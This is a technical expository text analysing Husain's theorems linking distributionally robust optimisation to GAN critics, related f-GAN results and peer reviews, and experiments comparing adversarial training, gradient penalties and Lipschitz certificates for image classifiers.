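The test class that defines an ambiguity ball also serves as the set of critics in a GAN. Two theorems in Husain's paper rely on this. Theorem 2 identifies the losses for which the simple penalty $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$ is exact, and these are optimal critics. Theorem 3 bounds how much the GAN objective can rise when the real data shift within a ball. More recently, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) uses the connection in reverse by building the ambiguity set from generative models.

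### When the loss is an optimal critic

For a distribution $\mu$, Husain considers the penalised critic loss

$$\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_\mu f+\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(f).$$

The critic loss is low for a function $f$ whose average is much higher under $\mu$ than under $P$, relative to its gauge. Theorem 2 states that $\Lambda_{\mathcal F,\varepsilon}(h)=\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$ if and only if, for some $\mu$, $h$ minimises this loss over all bounded functions. The printed statement omits the $\varepsilon$ in front of the gauge, but the proof in Husain's supplement includes it.

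Multiplying $f$ by a positive number multiplies the whole critic loss by that number, so its lowest value is either 0 or $-\infty$. It is $-\infty$ if $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,P)>\varepsilon$, because scaling up a good critic then lowers the loss without limit. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the lowest value is 0. A function $h$ with a positive gauge attains it only if

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu h-\mathbb{E}_P h=\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h).$$

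The left side is at most $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,P)\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$, so the distance must be $\varepsilon$, and $h/\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$ must be a test function whose expectations under $\mu$ and $P$ differ as much as possible. In GAN terms, the loss is an optimal critic up to scale. The distribution $\mu$ is also a worst-case distribution in the ball, since it raises the expected loss by the full penalty. The theorem therefore nearly restates the equality it characterises, but it narrows the search for losses that satisfy it.

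A short argument, not in Husain's paper, proves the useful direction without assuming compactness. Suppose that $h/\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$ is an optimal critic between $P$ and some $\mu$ at distance $D>0$. The mixture $(1-t)P+t\mu$ lies at distance $tD$ from $P$ and raises the expected loss by $tD\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$. For any $\varepsilon\le D$, setting $t=\varepsilon/D$ gives a distribution at distance $\varepsilon$ that raises the expected loss by $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h)$, the largest increase possible within the ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The penalty is therefore exact at every radius up to $D$.

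In the three-point example, $P$ puts all its mass at 0, and the losses at 0, 1 and 4 are 0, 2 and 3. The gauge is 2, so the candidate critic $h/2$ has values 0, 1 and 1.5. Its gap between $P$ and a point mass at 1 is 1, which equals the $W_1$ distance, so the penalty is exact up to radius 1. Any distribution further away has some mass at 4, and $h/2$ rises by only 1.5 over the distance of 4 from 0, so it is no longer optimal and the penalty is no longer exact. A loss proportional to $x$ is an optimal critic between 0 and 4, so its penalty is exact up to radius 4.

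Husain introduces the theorem as a condition for equality at all $\varepsilon>0$. But on a compact space, equality at every radius can hold only for losses with a gauge of 0, as with the Lipschitz penalty earlier. The theorem makes sense if it is applied to one radius at a time, with a different $\mu$ for each.

Its other direction requires a worst distribution to exist. The linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$ and unbounded inputs had a penalty of exactly 0.5, which the expected losses approached but never reached. So no $\mu$ makes that loss an optimal critic at radius 0.1, even though the simple penalty is exact. Husain's theorem does not cover this example because the data space is not compact.

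The theorem also shows why subtracting a constant from the loss can make the simple bound exact. For total variation, with critics taking values between $-1$ and $1$, an optimal critic equals $1$ wherever $\mu$ has more mass than $P$ and $-1$ wherever it has less. The three-point loss is $0$ where $P$ has its mass, but an optimal critic is $-1$ there, so the loss cannot be a multiple of one. Subtracting $1.5$ gives values of $-1.5$, $0.5$ and $1.5$, which is a multiple of an optimal critic between the points 0 and 4, and this is why the centred penalty was exact up to radius 2.

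### What an optimal critic guarantees

Husain's Corollary 2 applies Theorem 2 to both sides of a classification problem. Let $P_+$ be the real data and $P_-$ the generated data, and let $\mathcal F$ contain $-f$ for every $f$ it contains. If $h^*$ minimises $\mathbb{E}_{P_-}f-\mathbb{E}_{P_+}f+\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(f)$, then

$$\inf_{Q:\,d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P_+)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q h^*=\mathbb{E}_{P_+}h^*-\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h^*),$$

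and the highest average of $h^*$ over the ball around $P_-$ is $\mathbb{E}_{P_-}h^*+\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(h^*)$. Husain concludes that the classifier remains positive throughout the ball around the real data and negative throughout the ball around the generated data.

The two equalities are correct, but the conclusion about signs is not. The objective scales linearly, so a minimiser with a positive gauge exists only if $d_{\mathcal F}(P_+,P_-)=\varepsilon$. In that case, the ball around $P_+$ contains $P_-$, the distribution of the generated data. A classifier whose average is positive throughout that ball therefore has a positive average under $P_-$, so its average cannot also be negative throughout the ball around $P_-$.

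For example, let the generated data be at 0 and the real data at 3, with 1-Lipschitz test functions. At $\varepsilon=3$, the function $h^*(x)=x$ is a minimiser. Its lowest average over the ball around the real data is $3-3=0$, which equals its average on the generated data. If $\varepsilon$ is above 3, only constants minimise the objective. If $\varepsilon$ is below 3, there is no minimiser, because steeper critics always have a lower loss.

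A weaker statement holds. Let $D$ be the distance between $P_+$ and $P_-$, and let the threshold be halfway between an optimal critic's averages under the two distributions. The critic's average is then above the threshold under any $Q$ less than $D/2$ from the real data, and below it under any $Q$ less than $D/2$ from the generated data. In the example, the threshold and the radius $D/2$ are both 1.5. No critic can achieve a larger radius, because the equal mixture of $P_+$ and $P_-$ is at distance $D/2$ from both.

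If the objective uses the squared gauge as its penalty, $\lambda\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(f)^2$, then $D$ no longer has to equal a preset number, because the best multiple of an optimal test function is $D/(2\lambda)$ for every $D$. The minimiser is therefore an optimal critic up to scale, and the halfway result applies to it.

Husain also proposes a certificate for classifiers that were not trained in this way. For a classifier $h$ and a reference distribution $\rho$, the certificate is $\mathbb{E}_\rho h-\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(-h)$. If it is at least 0, the average output is at least 0 for every distribution in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $\rho$. Because this guarantee covers only the average, a classifier can meet it and still make many errors. For example, if $h(x)=x$ and $\rho$ puts equal weight on two inputs from the positive class, 10 and $-1$, the average output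 is 4.5. With $W_1$ and a radius of 0.5, the certificate is 4, although the classifier mislabels half the data.

A single input can be certified by taking $\rho$ to be a point mass on it. The $W_1$ ball then contains every point mass within $\varepsilon$ of that input, so if the score there is at least $\varepsilon$ times the Lipschitz constant, moving the input by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot make the score negative. This is the ordinary Lipschitz bound on adversarial attacks. Averages are also the right quantity for a smoothed classifier, which labels an input by averaging its outputs over random noise added to that input. Husain takes the definition of certified robustness from work by Dvijotham and colleagues on such classifiers.

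### The GAN objective when the real data can shift

Theorem 3 covers a wide class of GANs that Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, derived from f-divergences. Let $\varphi$ be a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$, as in the definition of an f-divergence, and let $\varphi^*(y)=\sup_s\,[sy-\varphi(s)]$ be its conjugate. For real data $P$, generated data $Q_G$ and a class $\mathcal C$ of critics, the objective is

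$$V(P,Q_G)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\big(\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_{Q_G}\varphi^*(f)\big).$$

If $\mathcal C$ contains all bounded functions, $V$ equals the f-divergence $D_\varphi(P,Q_G)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance, has $\varphi^*(y)=e^y-1$. If $\varphi$ is 0 at 1 and infinite elsewhere, then $\varphi^*(y)=y$ and the objective is the IPM with test class $\mathcal C$. (As printed, Theorem 3 requires $\varphi$ to be finite everywhere, which excludes this case, but its proof does not use the requirement.)

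The theorem bounds the objective when an adversary can replace the real data with any $Q$ in a ball around them:

$$\sup_{Q:\,d_{\mathcal F}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}V(Q,Q_G)\;\le\;V(P,Q_G)+\varepsilon\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\Theta_{\mathcal F}(f).$$

The proof first exchanges the supremum over $Q$ with the one over critics, which is always possible for two suprema. For a fixed critic, only $\mathbb{E}_Q f$ depends on $Q$, so Husain's exact theorem applies:

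$$\sup_Q V(Q,Q_G)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal C}\big(\mathbb{E}_P f+\Lambda_{\mathcal F,\varepsilon}(f)-\mathbb{E}_{Q_G}\varphi^*(f)\big).$$

The penalty $\Lambda_{\mathcal F,\varepsilon}(f)$ is at most $\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(f)$, which follows from replacing each critic's gauge with the largest gauge in $\mathcal C$. The bound is infinite if the gauges are unbounded, as they are for a $W_1$ ball and a neural-network critic with unrestricted weights.

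When the critics are the test functions of the ball, no gauge exceeds 1 and the added term is at most $\varepsilon$. For a GAN that uses an IPM, the theorem is then the triangle inequality:

$$d_{\mathcal C}(Q,Q_G)\le d_{\mathcal C}(Q,P)+d_{\mathcal C}(P,Q_G)\le\varepsilon+d_{\mathcal C}(P,Q_G).$$

Suppose the real data are at 0 on the line, the generator always outputs 3, and the critics are 1-Lipschitz, so the objective is 3. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the worst shift moves the real data to $-0.5$ and raises the objective to 3.5, so the bound is exact. If the data space were $[0,3]$, the real data could not move further from the generator, and the worst case would remain 3.

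The added term is the same for every generator, so minimising the bound over generators is ordinary GAN training, whatever the radius. Minimising the exact worst case can select a different generator. For example, let the data space be $[0,4]$, with the real data at 0, and compare a generator that always outputs 1 with one that always outputs 2.

| Generator output | Objective | Bound at $\varepsilon=3$ | Exact worst case at $\varepsilon=3$ |
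|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The worst shift for the first generator moves three quarters of the real data to 4. The second generator is in the middle of the data space, so no real data can be more than 2 away from it. Exact robust training would therefore select the second generator, while minimising the bound selects the first. The exact criterion agrees with ordinary training below radius 2. At radius 3, the second generator would score better on the exact criterion than a generator that reproduces the real data perfectly, whose worst case is 3. A user who wants realistic samples may not want this kind of robustness.

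### Robust critics

The adversary in Theorem 3 works against the generator. In the exact formula, the penalty enters the critic's maximisation with a plus sign, so it favours critics with a large gauge. The penalties that designers add to critics have the opposite sign and correspond to an adversary that works against the critic by moving the real and generated data closer together.

If each of the two distributions can shift by up to $\varepsilon$ and the test class contains $-f$ for every $f$, applying the exact theorem to both sides shows that the critic's worst loss is at most

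$$\mathbb{E}_{P_-}f-\mathbb{E}_{P_+}f+2\varepsilon\,\Theta_{\mathcal F}(f).$$

Training a critic on this sum minimises an upper bound on its worst-case loss. If the distance between real and generated data exceeds $2\varepsilon$, some critic has a positive gap for every pair of shifts. Otherwise the two balls intersect and no critic can separate them, which agrees with the halfway result above.

Husain describes Theorem 3 as, to the best of his knowledge, the first analysis of f-GANs with ambiguity sets defined by a divergence. Slightly earlier, *Robust Generative Adversarial Network* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, April 2020) proposed a worst-case training method with three Wasserstein balls, around the input noise, the real data and the generated data. The algorithm perturbs each noise vector to make the generator's output easier to reject, and trains the generator on the result. It also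 perturbs real and generated images to make them harder to tell apart, and trains the critic on those. The adversary in Husain's theorem does the opposite of the one in this critic step.

Their theory bounds the difference between the objective on the sample and in the population. The bound is smaller for the robust GAN if its loss varies less near the training points than an ordinary GAN's loss does. A smaller upper bound does not prove that the robust GAN generalises better. Husain's analysis is more general in that it covers every IPM ball, though it is not the first analysis of robust GANs.

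*Optimal Regularization Under Uncertainty* (Leong, O'Reilly and Soh, 2025) studies a related problem with only one distribution. It seeks a regulariser for image reconstruction and similar tasks that is low on realistic data and high elsewhere, much like a critic with its sign reversed. Each candidate $f$ measures how far a fixed shape of volume 1 must stretch to contain the data point. The volume requirement stops $f$ from being low everywhere, as the generated data would in GAN training.

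Without robustness, the problem has no solution for a finite dataset. A shape made of long, thin spikes through the training points can have a volume of 1 while $f$ is arbitrarily close to 0 at those points. Moving a point slightly off its spike makes $f$ very large. Leong and colleagues instead minimise the highest average of $f$ over all distributions in a ball around the data, and find that a $W_1$ ball favours regularisers with smaller Lipschitz constants. As the radius changes, their solutions range from memorising the training data to treating all directions alike.

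### Classifiers trained on generated data

Some developers train classifiers on the output of a GAN. Husain suggests that if the GAN had regularised critics, a classifier trained in this way will be robust. Theorem 3 does not imply this, because it bounds the GAN objective and says nothing about any classifier's loss. A guarantee needs another step. If $h$ is the classifier's loss and $Q$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the real data $P$, then for an IPM-based GAN

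$$\mathbb{E}_Q h\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_G}h+\Theta_{\mathcal C}(h)\,\big(d_{\mathcal C}(P,Q_G)+\varepsilon\big).$$

The bound is finite only if the loss lies in some multiple of the critics' closed convex hull. The critics must also receive each image's label, since otherwise mislabelling images would not change the distance the critics define.

Suppose the critics are 1-Lipschitz, the loss has a Lipschitz constant of 5, the generated data are at distance 0.1 from the real data, and the real data may shift by another 0.1. The expected loss after the shift is then at most 1 above the expected loss on the generated data. The 0-1 loss has an infinite Lipschitz constant, so it has no such bound. If all the generated points lie 0.01 from the decision boundary on the correct side, a shift of 0.02 can raise the error rate from 0 to 1. A bound on the expected hinge loss also bounds the error rate, because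 hinge loss is never below 0-1 loss.

In practice, the distance $d_{\mathcal C}(P,Q_G)$ is hard to measure because it is a supremum over all critics, and the critic found by training gives only a lower bound on it. A small estimated distance at the end of training may mean that the generator is good or that the search missed a better critic.

The main inequality predates Husain's paper. In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) write a function $g$ as a constant plus a weighted sum of critics and define its variation norm as the smallest possible sum of the absolute weights. They prove that the averages of $g$ under two distributions differ by at most this norm times the distance the critics define between the distributions. If the class contains $-f$ for every critic $f$, the variation norm is essentially the smallest gauge that can be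 reached by subtracting a constant from $g$.

For a function outside the span of the critics, they approximate it by one with a variation norm of at most $r$. If the largest error is $e(r)$, the averages of $g$ differ by at most

$$\inf_{r\ge0}\,\{2e(r)+r\,d_{\mathcal C}\}.$$

Husain later used the same kind of split for the exact penalty, measuring one part by its height and the other by its gauge. The split does not give a useful bound for 0-1 loss when the critics are continuous. Any continuous approximation is off by at least 1/2 near a decision boundary, so the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because an error rate never exceeds 1.

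### Restricted critics combine two distances

Practical f-GANs use a smaller critic class than all bounded functions, so their objective is no longer an f-divergence. Liu and Chaudhuri proved that if the class is convex and contains every critic shifted by any constant, the objective equals

$$V(P,Q_G)=\inf_R\,\big\{D_\varphi(R,Q_G)+d_{\mathcal C}(P,R)\big\}.$$

The intermediate distribution $R$ reweights the generator's output, and the f-divergence penalises this reweighting. The IPM then measures the remaining discrepancy between $R$ and the real data. This is again an infimal convolution, but on distributions instead of losses.

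This example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and critics with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. If the generator outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability and the real data are at 1.1, the ordinary divergence is infinite because the generator never produces 1.1, while the $W_1$ distance is 0.6.

| $L$ | Mass of $R$ at 1 | Divergence part | IPM part | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
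| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.369 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1.693 |

With nearly flat critics, the objective penalises reweighting more heavily than transport, so $R$ stays close to the generator's distribution. The objective divided by $L$ is 0.588, close to the $W_1$ distance. With steep critics, $R$ puts almost all its mass at 1 and transport covers the remaining 0.1. As $L$ grows, the objective increases without bound because the divergence it approaches is infinite.

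In *(f,Γ)-Divergences*, where $f$ is the convex function written $\varphi$ here and $\Gamma$ is the critic class, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2020) prove both limits in general. They add a search over constants to the definition of the objective, so the critic class need not contain shifted copies of its critics. This extends the formula to the classes for total variation and, under suitable conditions, MMD. Their version also uses ordinary probability distributions, while Liu and Chaudhuri allow finitely additive ones. The critics must be bounded and continuous, and their class must be convex, be closed in a suitable sense and contain 0. There are also conditions on $\varphi$, which hold for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The objective is never larger than either the f-divergence or the IPM, so it can be finite when the f-divergence is infinite.

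The formula also gives a second proof of Theorem 3 when the ball and the critics use the same class. Only the IPM term involves the real data, and by the triangle inequality this term rises by at most $\varepsilon$ when the data move by $\varepsilon$. In the example with $L=1$, moving the real data from 1.1 to $1.1+\varepsilon$ raises the objective by exactly $\varepsilon$.

If the generator can reproduce the real data exactly, restricting the critics need not change the solution. Birrell and colleagues give conditions under which the combined distance is 0 only between identical distributions. *Smoothness and Stability in GANs* (2020) proves a related result for GAN objectives that are 0 at their minimiser and meet certain conditions. Infimal convolution with a regulariser that grows without limit leaves the minimiser of such an objective unchanged.

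When the generator can't match the data, the critic class does affect the result. Liu and Chaudhuri illustrate this with critics that are weighted sums of fixed features plus a constant, where the weight vector has length at most $B$. The IPM part is then $B$ times the distance between the feature averages of $P$ and $R$. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best generator differs from both the maximum-likelihood solution and the generator whose feature averages are closest to those of the data. If $B$ is infinite, $R$ must match the feature averages of $P$ exactly, and training selects the generator with the smallest divergence from some such $R$.

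### How large the critic class should be

A larger critic class can detect more differences between real and generated data, but it also fits more of the random noise in a finite sample. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call this the trade-off between discrimination and generalisation. They prove that a class of bounded continuous critics separates every pair of different distributions if linear combinations of its critics, plus a constant, can approximate every bounded continuous function. On a compact data space, this condition is also necessary, and even critics with a single ReLU unit and bounded weights satisfy it, though sigmoid units need unbounded weights.

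A class of critics can separate all distributions but separate some of them only very weakly. For single ReLU critics on the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, the paper bounds the bounded-Lipschitz distance, a close relative of the Dudley metric, by roughly the critics' distance raised to the power $2/(d+3)$. In ten dimensions, a critics' distance of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.49, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

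The generalisation half starts from the triangle inequality. Let $P^\star$ be the population, $P$ the training sample and $\hat Q$ the trained generator's distribution, whose distance from $P$ is within $\tau$ of the lowest possible. Then

$$d_{\mathcal C}(P^\star,\hat Q)\;\le\;\inf_G d_{\mathcal C}(P^\star,Q_G)+2\,d_{\mathcal C}(P^\star,P)+\tau .$$

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues bound the middle term with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well critics can fit random labels. It is the average of the best score that any critic achieves when each training point is given a random sign. For critics that are single ReLUs with unit weights on the unit ball, twice the sampling error is at most 0.126 with 10,000 points and 95 per cent confidence, in any dimension. The bound does not depend on the number of possible generators. A generator that outputs only the training images has a distance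 of 0 from the sample and satisfies the guarantee, so the theorem does not rule out memorisation.

This success depends partly on measuring the result in the critics' own distance. Under the bounded-Lipschitz distance, which is the same for every critic class, the paper's rate for single ReLU critics is about $n^{-1/(d+3)}$ when some generator matches the population. In ten dimensions, halving this bound requires about 8,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much under the critics' own distance.

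The likelihood of new data is an even stricter measure. The sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between real and generated data equals the difference between the average log density ratio on real data and on generated data. The critics' distance controls this difference only if the log density ratio has a finite variation norm or the critics can approximate it. Images often concentrate on thin regions where densities are extreme or don't exist, so the log density ratio may have neither property. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest this may explain experiments in which the GAN loss improved while the likelihood of both training and test data fell.

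Husain proposes a parallel trade-off between discrimination and robustness. When the critics serve as the test functions that define the ball, a smaller critic class gives a larger ball at the same radius. The robustness guarantee then covers more distribution shifts, but the GAN objective is worse at distinguishing distributions. If the class contains only constants, the ball contains every distribution, but the objective is 0 for every generator.

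Part of this trade-off comes from scaling. Doubling every critic halves the ball in this sense and doubles the objective, but changes nothing else. The rest comes from shifts that the critics cannot detect. With linear critics, as with the earlier linear kernel, a ball of radius 0 contains every distribution with the same mean as its centre. If the real data are $-1$ and $1$ with equal probability, a generator that always outputs 0 therefore has a perfect score. The guarantee covers a very large set of shifts only because the objective depends on nothing but the mean.

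For a fixed $W_1$ ball, the added term in Theorem 3 is $\varepsilon$ times the Lipschitz constant of the steepest critic. Single ReLU critics with unit weights can have a slope of 1, so their added term is the same as for the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions, which discriminates much better. Removing critics improves this guarantee only if it removes the steepest ones, whereas sampling error depends on the richness of the whole class. Theorem 3 also covers sampling error when the shift is the difference between sample and population, because taking $Q=P^\star$ bounds the population objective by the training objective plus the sampling error.

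### The peer reviews

The peer reviewers of Husain's paper valued the general treatment of DRO more than the results on GANs. One called the GAN section probably the paper's greatest weakness, because it did not explain what a GAN should be robust to, or why. The same reviewer noted that Gao, Chen and Kleywegt had already studied GAN training and its penalties through DRO. Another doubted that the robustness of GANs mattered to practitioners and rated the paper marginally below the acceptance threshold. A third regretted that the paper had no experiments and no tractable algorithm for robust GANs. None of the four reported a serious error in the proofs.

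The meta-reviewer recommended accepting Husain's paper, largely because Husain's response clarified the consequences and the connection to adversarial attacks, but noted that some of these consequences are unsurprising, since in the Wasserstein case the theory reduces to bounding an attack with the Lipschitz constant. Chen and colleagues later credited the paper with unifying earlier work on DRO and revealing an interesting link to GANs.

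One reviewer also asked whether the results suggest a better way to train critics. Theorem 3 does not, because the term it adds is constant for any given critic class. Applying Theorem 1 to the critic's own loss suggests adding a penalty of $2\varepsilon$ times the gauge, but the paper does not derive this.

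## Experiments on classifiers trained with gradient and Lipschitz penalties

Gradient and Lipschitz penalties make image classifiers harder to fool with small perturbations. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a gradient penalty achieves about nine tenths of the standard defence's accuracy under attack, with less than two thirds of the computation. This does not establish that the penalties protect against a change of hospital or camera, which may alter images by more than a small perturbation.

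To measure accuracy under attack, researchers search for a perturbation within a fixed limit that makes the network misclassify the input. They usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back if the perturbation exceeds the limit. PGD can miss a successful perturbation, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on images perturbed by such a search.

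Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, write adversarial training as DRO with a transport cost of zero for moves within the perturbation limit and infinity for longer ones. This makes the ambiguity set a $W_\infty$ ball, so adversarial training is exact worst-case training over that ball whenever its search finds the worst perturbation.

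### A training loop for the $W_2$ ball

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the price of moving data instead of the radius. They replace the loss at a training point $z_0$ with

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\big[h(z)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2\big],$$

which is the inner problem of the $W_2$ dual. Inputs can move but labels cannot. The training loop takes a training example, runs 15 steps of gradient ascent on the bracket, and updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed example. It takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

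If $\gamma$ is large enough, the subtracted term curves more sharply than the loss, so the bracket has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. With this cost, $\gamma$ must exceed half the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient. For the earlier loss $x^2$ with training points 1 and 3, any $\gamma$ above 1 is enough. At $\gamma=23.4$, the ascent moves the points to 1.045 and 3.134, which form the worst distribution in the $W_2$ ball of radius 0.1. The user therefore calculates the radius after training, from the distances that the points moved.

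The same calculation gives a certificate that, for every radius $\varepsilon$, the worst expected loss on the training set is at most $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$. In the example, this bound is exact at radius 0.1, where it equals 5.457. At radius 0.2, the same $\gamma$ gives a bound of 6.158, while the true worst case is 5.934. A guarantee for the population needs an extra term for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues concede that this term may be too large for security-critical uses and leave it out of their plots.

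The certificate also requires the ascent to find the peak, and finding it is NP-hard in general for ReLU networks. They therefore used exponential linear units, which are smooth, in a convolutional network for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They compared their method with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training with matching perturbation sizes. All five networks classified at least 99 per cent of the unperturbed test images correctly. The $W_2$ method was the most robust to PGD attacks, whether the attack limited the Euclidean distance or the largest change to any pixel.

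The bracket was concave for 98 per cent of the training images, so even here the proof did not cover the other 2 per cent. After they halved $\gamma$ to train against larger perturbations, the bracket was non-concave for more than 10 per cent of the images, and the methods became harder to tell apart. Adversarial training with perturbations measured by their largest pixel change did better than the $W_2$ method under large attacks and worse under imperceptible ones.

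Later methods let the attacker move each input freely up to a distance $\delta$ and penalise only the movement beyond it. Some also add an f-divergence to the transport cost, which gives more weight to the perturbed examples with the highest loss. Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which each of these changes improved robustness. They prove that, for a fixed radius, the lowest worst-case loss on the sample approaches that in the population as the sample grows, provided that the losses are bounded and share a Lipschitz constant and that the complexity of the models is limited.

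### Penalising the gradient instead of searching for attacks

A gradient penalty avoids the inner search. If $H$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient and $\gamma>H/2$, then

$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)\le h(z_0)+\frac{\|\nabla h(z_0)\|^2}{4\gamma-2H}.$$

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, use a bound of this kind to justify adding $\frac\lambda2\|\nabla h\|_*^2$ to the loss. For attacks that limit the largest pixel change, the dual norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The coefficient $\lambda$ includes both $\gamma$ and $H$, so the user doesn't have to compute $H$, but we don't know which radius a tuned $\lambda$ corresponds to.

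Training with this penalty normally requires differentiating the gradient with respect to the weights. To save time, Finlay and Oberman moved each image a small distance along its gradient and penalised the squared rate at which the loss changed. They tested ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They ran four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, on each of 1,000 images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The table gives error rates in per cent, with limits on the pixel change for pixel values between 0 and 1.

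| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4 | 70.8 | 98.9 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, limit 2/255 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 53.9 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 16.3 | 22.9 | 46.0 | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 6.5 | 24.9 | 70.4 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 9.0 | 18.5 | 58.7 | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 percentage points, which is the gap under attacks of 8/255 between the network with the stronger penalty and the one trained against attacks of 2/255. The network trained against attacks of 8/255 does almost 13 points better than the penalised one, but makes nearly twice as many errors on unperturbed images.

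On ImageNet, the stronger penalty reduced the error rate at 2/255 from 90.2 to 52.8 per cent, where an error means the correct label was not among the network's top five. At 8/255 the error rate was still 95.9 per cent. Multi-step adversarial training was not run on ImageNet because it would have taken too long, so we can't compare the two methods on large images from these results.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made that comparison in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, using a Swin transformer, a modern image network. Both methods started from the same kind of pretrained network. For the attack, they used AutoAttack, a standard suite that includes attacks without access to gradients. This table gives accuracy in per cent.

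| Training on ImageNet | No attack | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial, limit 4/255 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

Each training batch took 1.8 seconds with the penalty and 2.9 seconds with adversarial training, which used three PGD steps. The gap in accuracy widens from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the limit grows, which one would expect from a first-order approximation. But the comparison at the smaller limits may favour the penalty, because adversarial training used a limit of 4/255 throughout.

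Their penalty is the average sum of absolute derivatives, the first-order penalty for the $W_\infty$ ball, and in theory its coefficient equals the radius. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, however, multiplied the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the penalty by 1.2, which corresponds to a radius of 6/255. Weights of 0.6 and 1.4, equivalent to about 9/255, raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5 per cent and lowered accuracy without an attack by 1.5 points. The most effective coefficient was therefore more than twice the theoretical one. This may be because the first-order penalty leaves out curvature, or because they tuned for accuracy while the theory concerns the expected loss.

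Earlier work had found gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difference to ReLU units. They replaced the ReLUs in an older network, ResNet-50, with either GeLU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives, and trained each version with both methods. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, both in per cent.

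| Unit | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 / 6.8 | 59.5 / 31.6 |
| GeLU | 60.3 / 30.0 | 59.3 / 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 / 30.6 | 60.6 / 33.4 |

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks, so the penalty is not differentiable there and gradient descent may fail to reduce it. This agrees with the theorems, which need extra conditions for losses with kinks. Finlay and Oberman's penalty did work with ReLUs, perhaps because it compares the loss at two separate points and so is affected by a kink between them. The two studies also used different data and penalty strengths.

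*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a penalty that takes no derivative with respect to the input. At each step, training computes a few input directions and penalises the network along them. On images with 784 pixels, seven of these directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations, while seven random directions accounted for almost none. The method requires slightly less computation than adversarial training with three PGD steps. Multi-step adversarial training was still substantially better against large perturbations.

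All these results depend on the quality of the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that gradient-based searches need not find even a nearly optimal perturbation, and that researchers use them both to train and to evaluate networks. This problem is especially likely with gradient penalties. With the earlier loss $1-\cos(kx)$, for example, a gradient-based attack that starts at 0 never moves, because the gradient there is zero. Attacks that don't use gradients help to detect such cases, as do perturbations computed for a different network. Against the network in the 2026 study, perturbations from a different network worked considerably less well than direct attacks, as expected if the direct attacks had a useful gradient to follow.

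### Lipschitz bounds and certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given distance can succeed, so it does not require a search for attacks. If the network's score for the correct class exceeds the next highest score by $m$, and this gap has Lipschitz constant $K$, then by the earlier Lipschitz bound on attacks, no perturbation shorter than $m/K$ can change the classification. Certified accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which $m/K$ is at least $\varepsilon$. It is a lower bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

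Finlay and Oberman's experiments show how far apart such bounds can be. For Euclidean perturbations, the table gives the average distance within which the Lipschitz bound rules out an attack and the average length of the shortest attack found.

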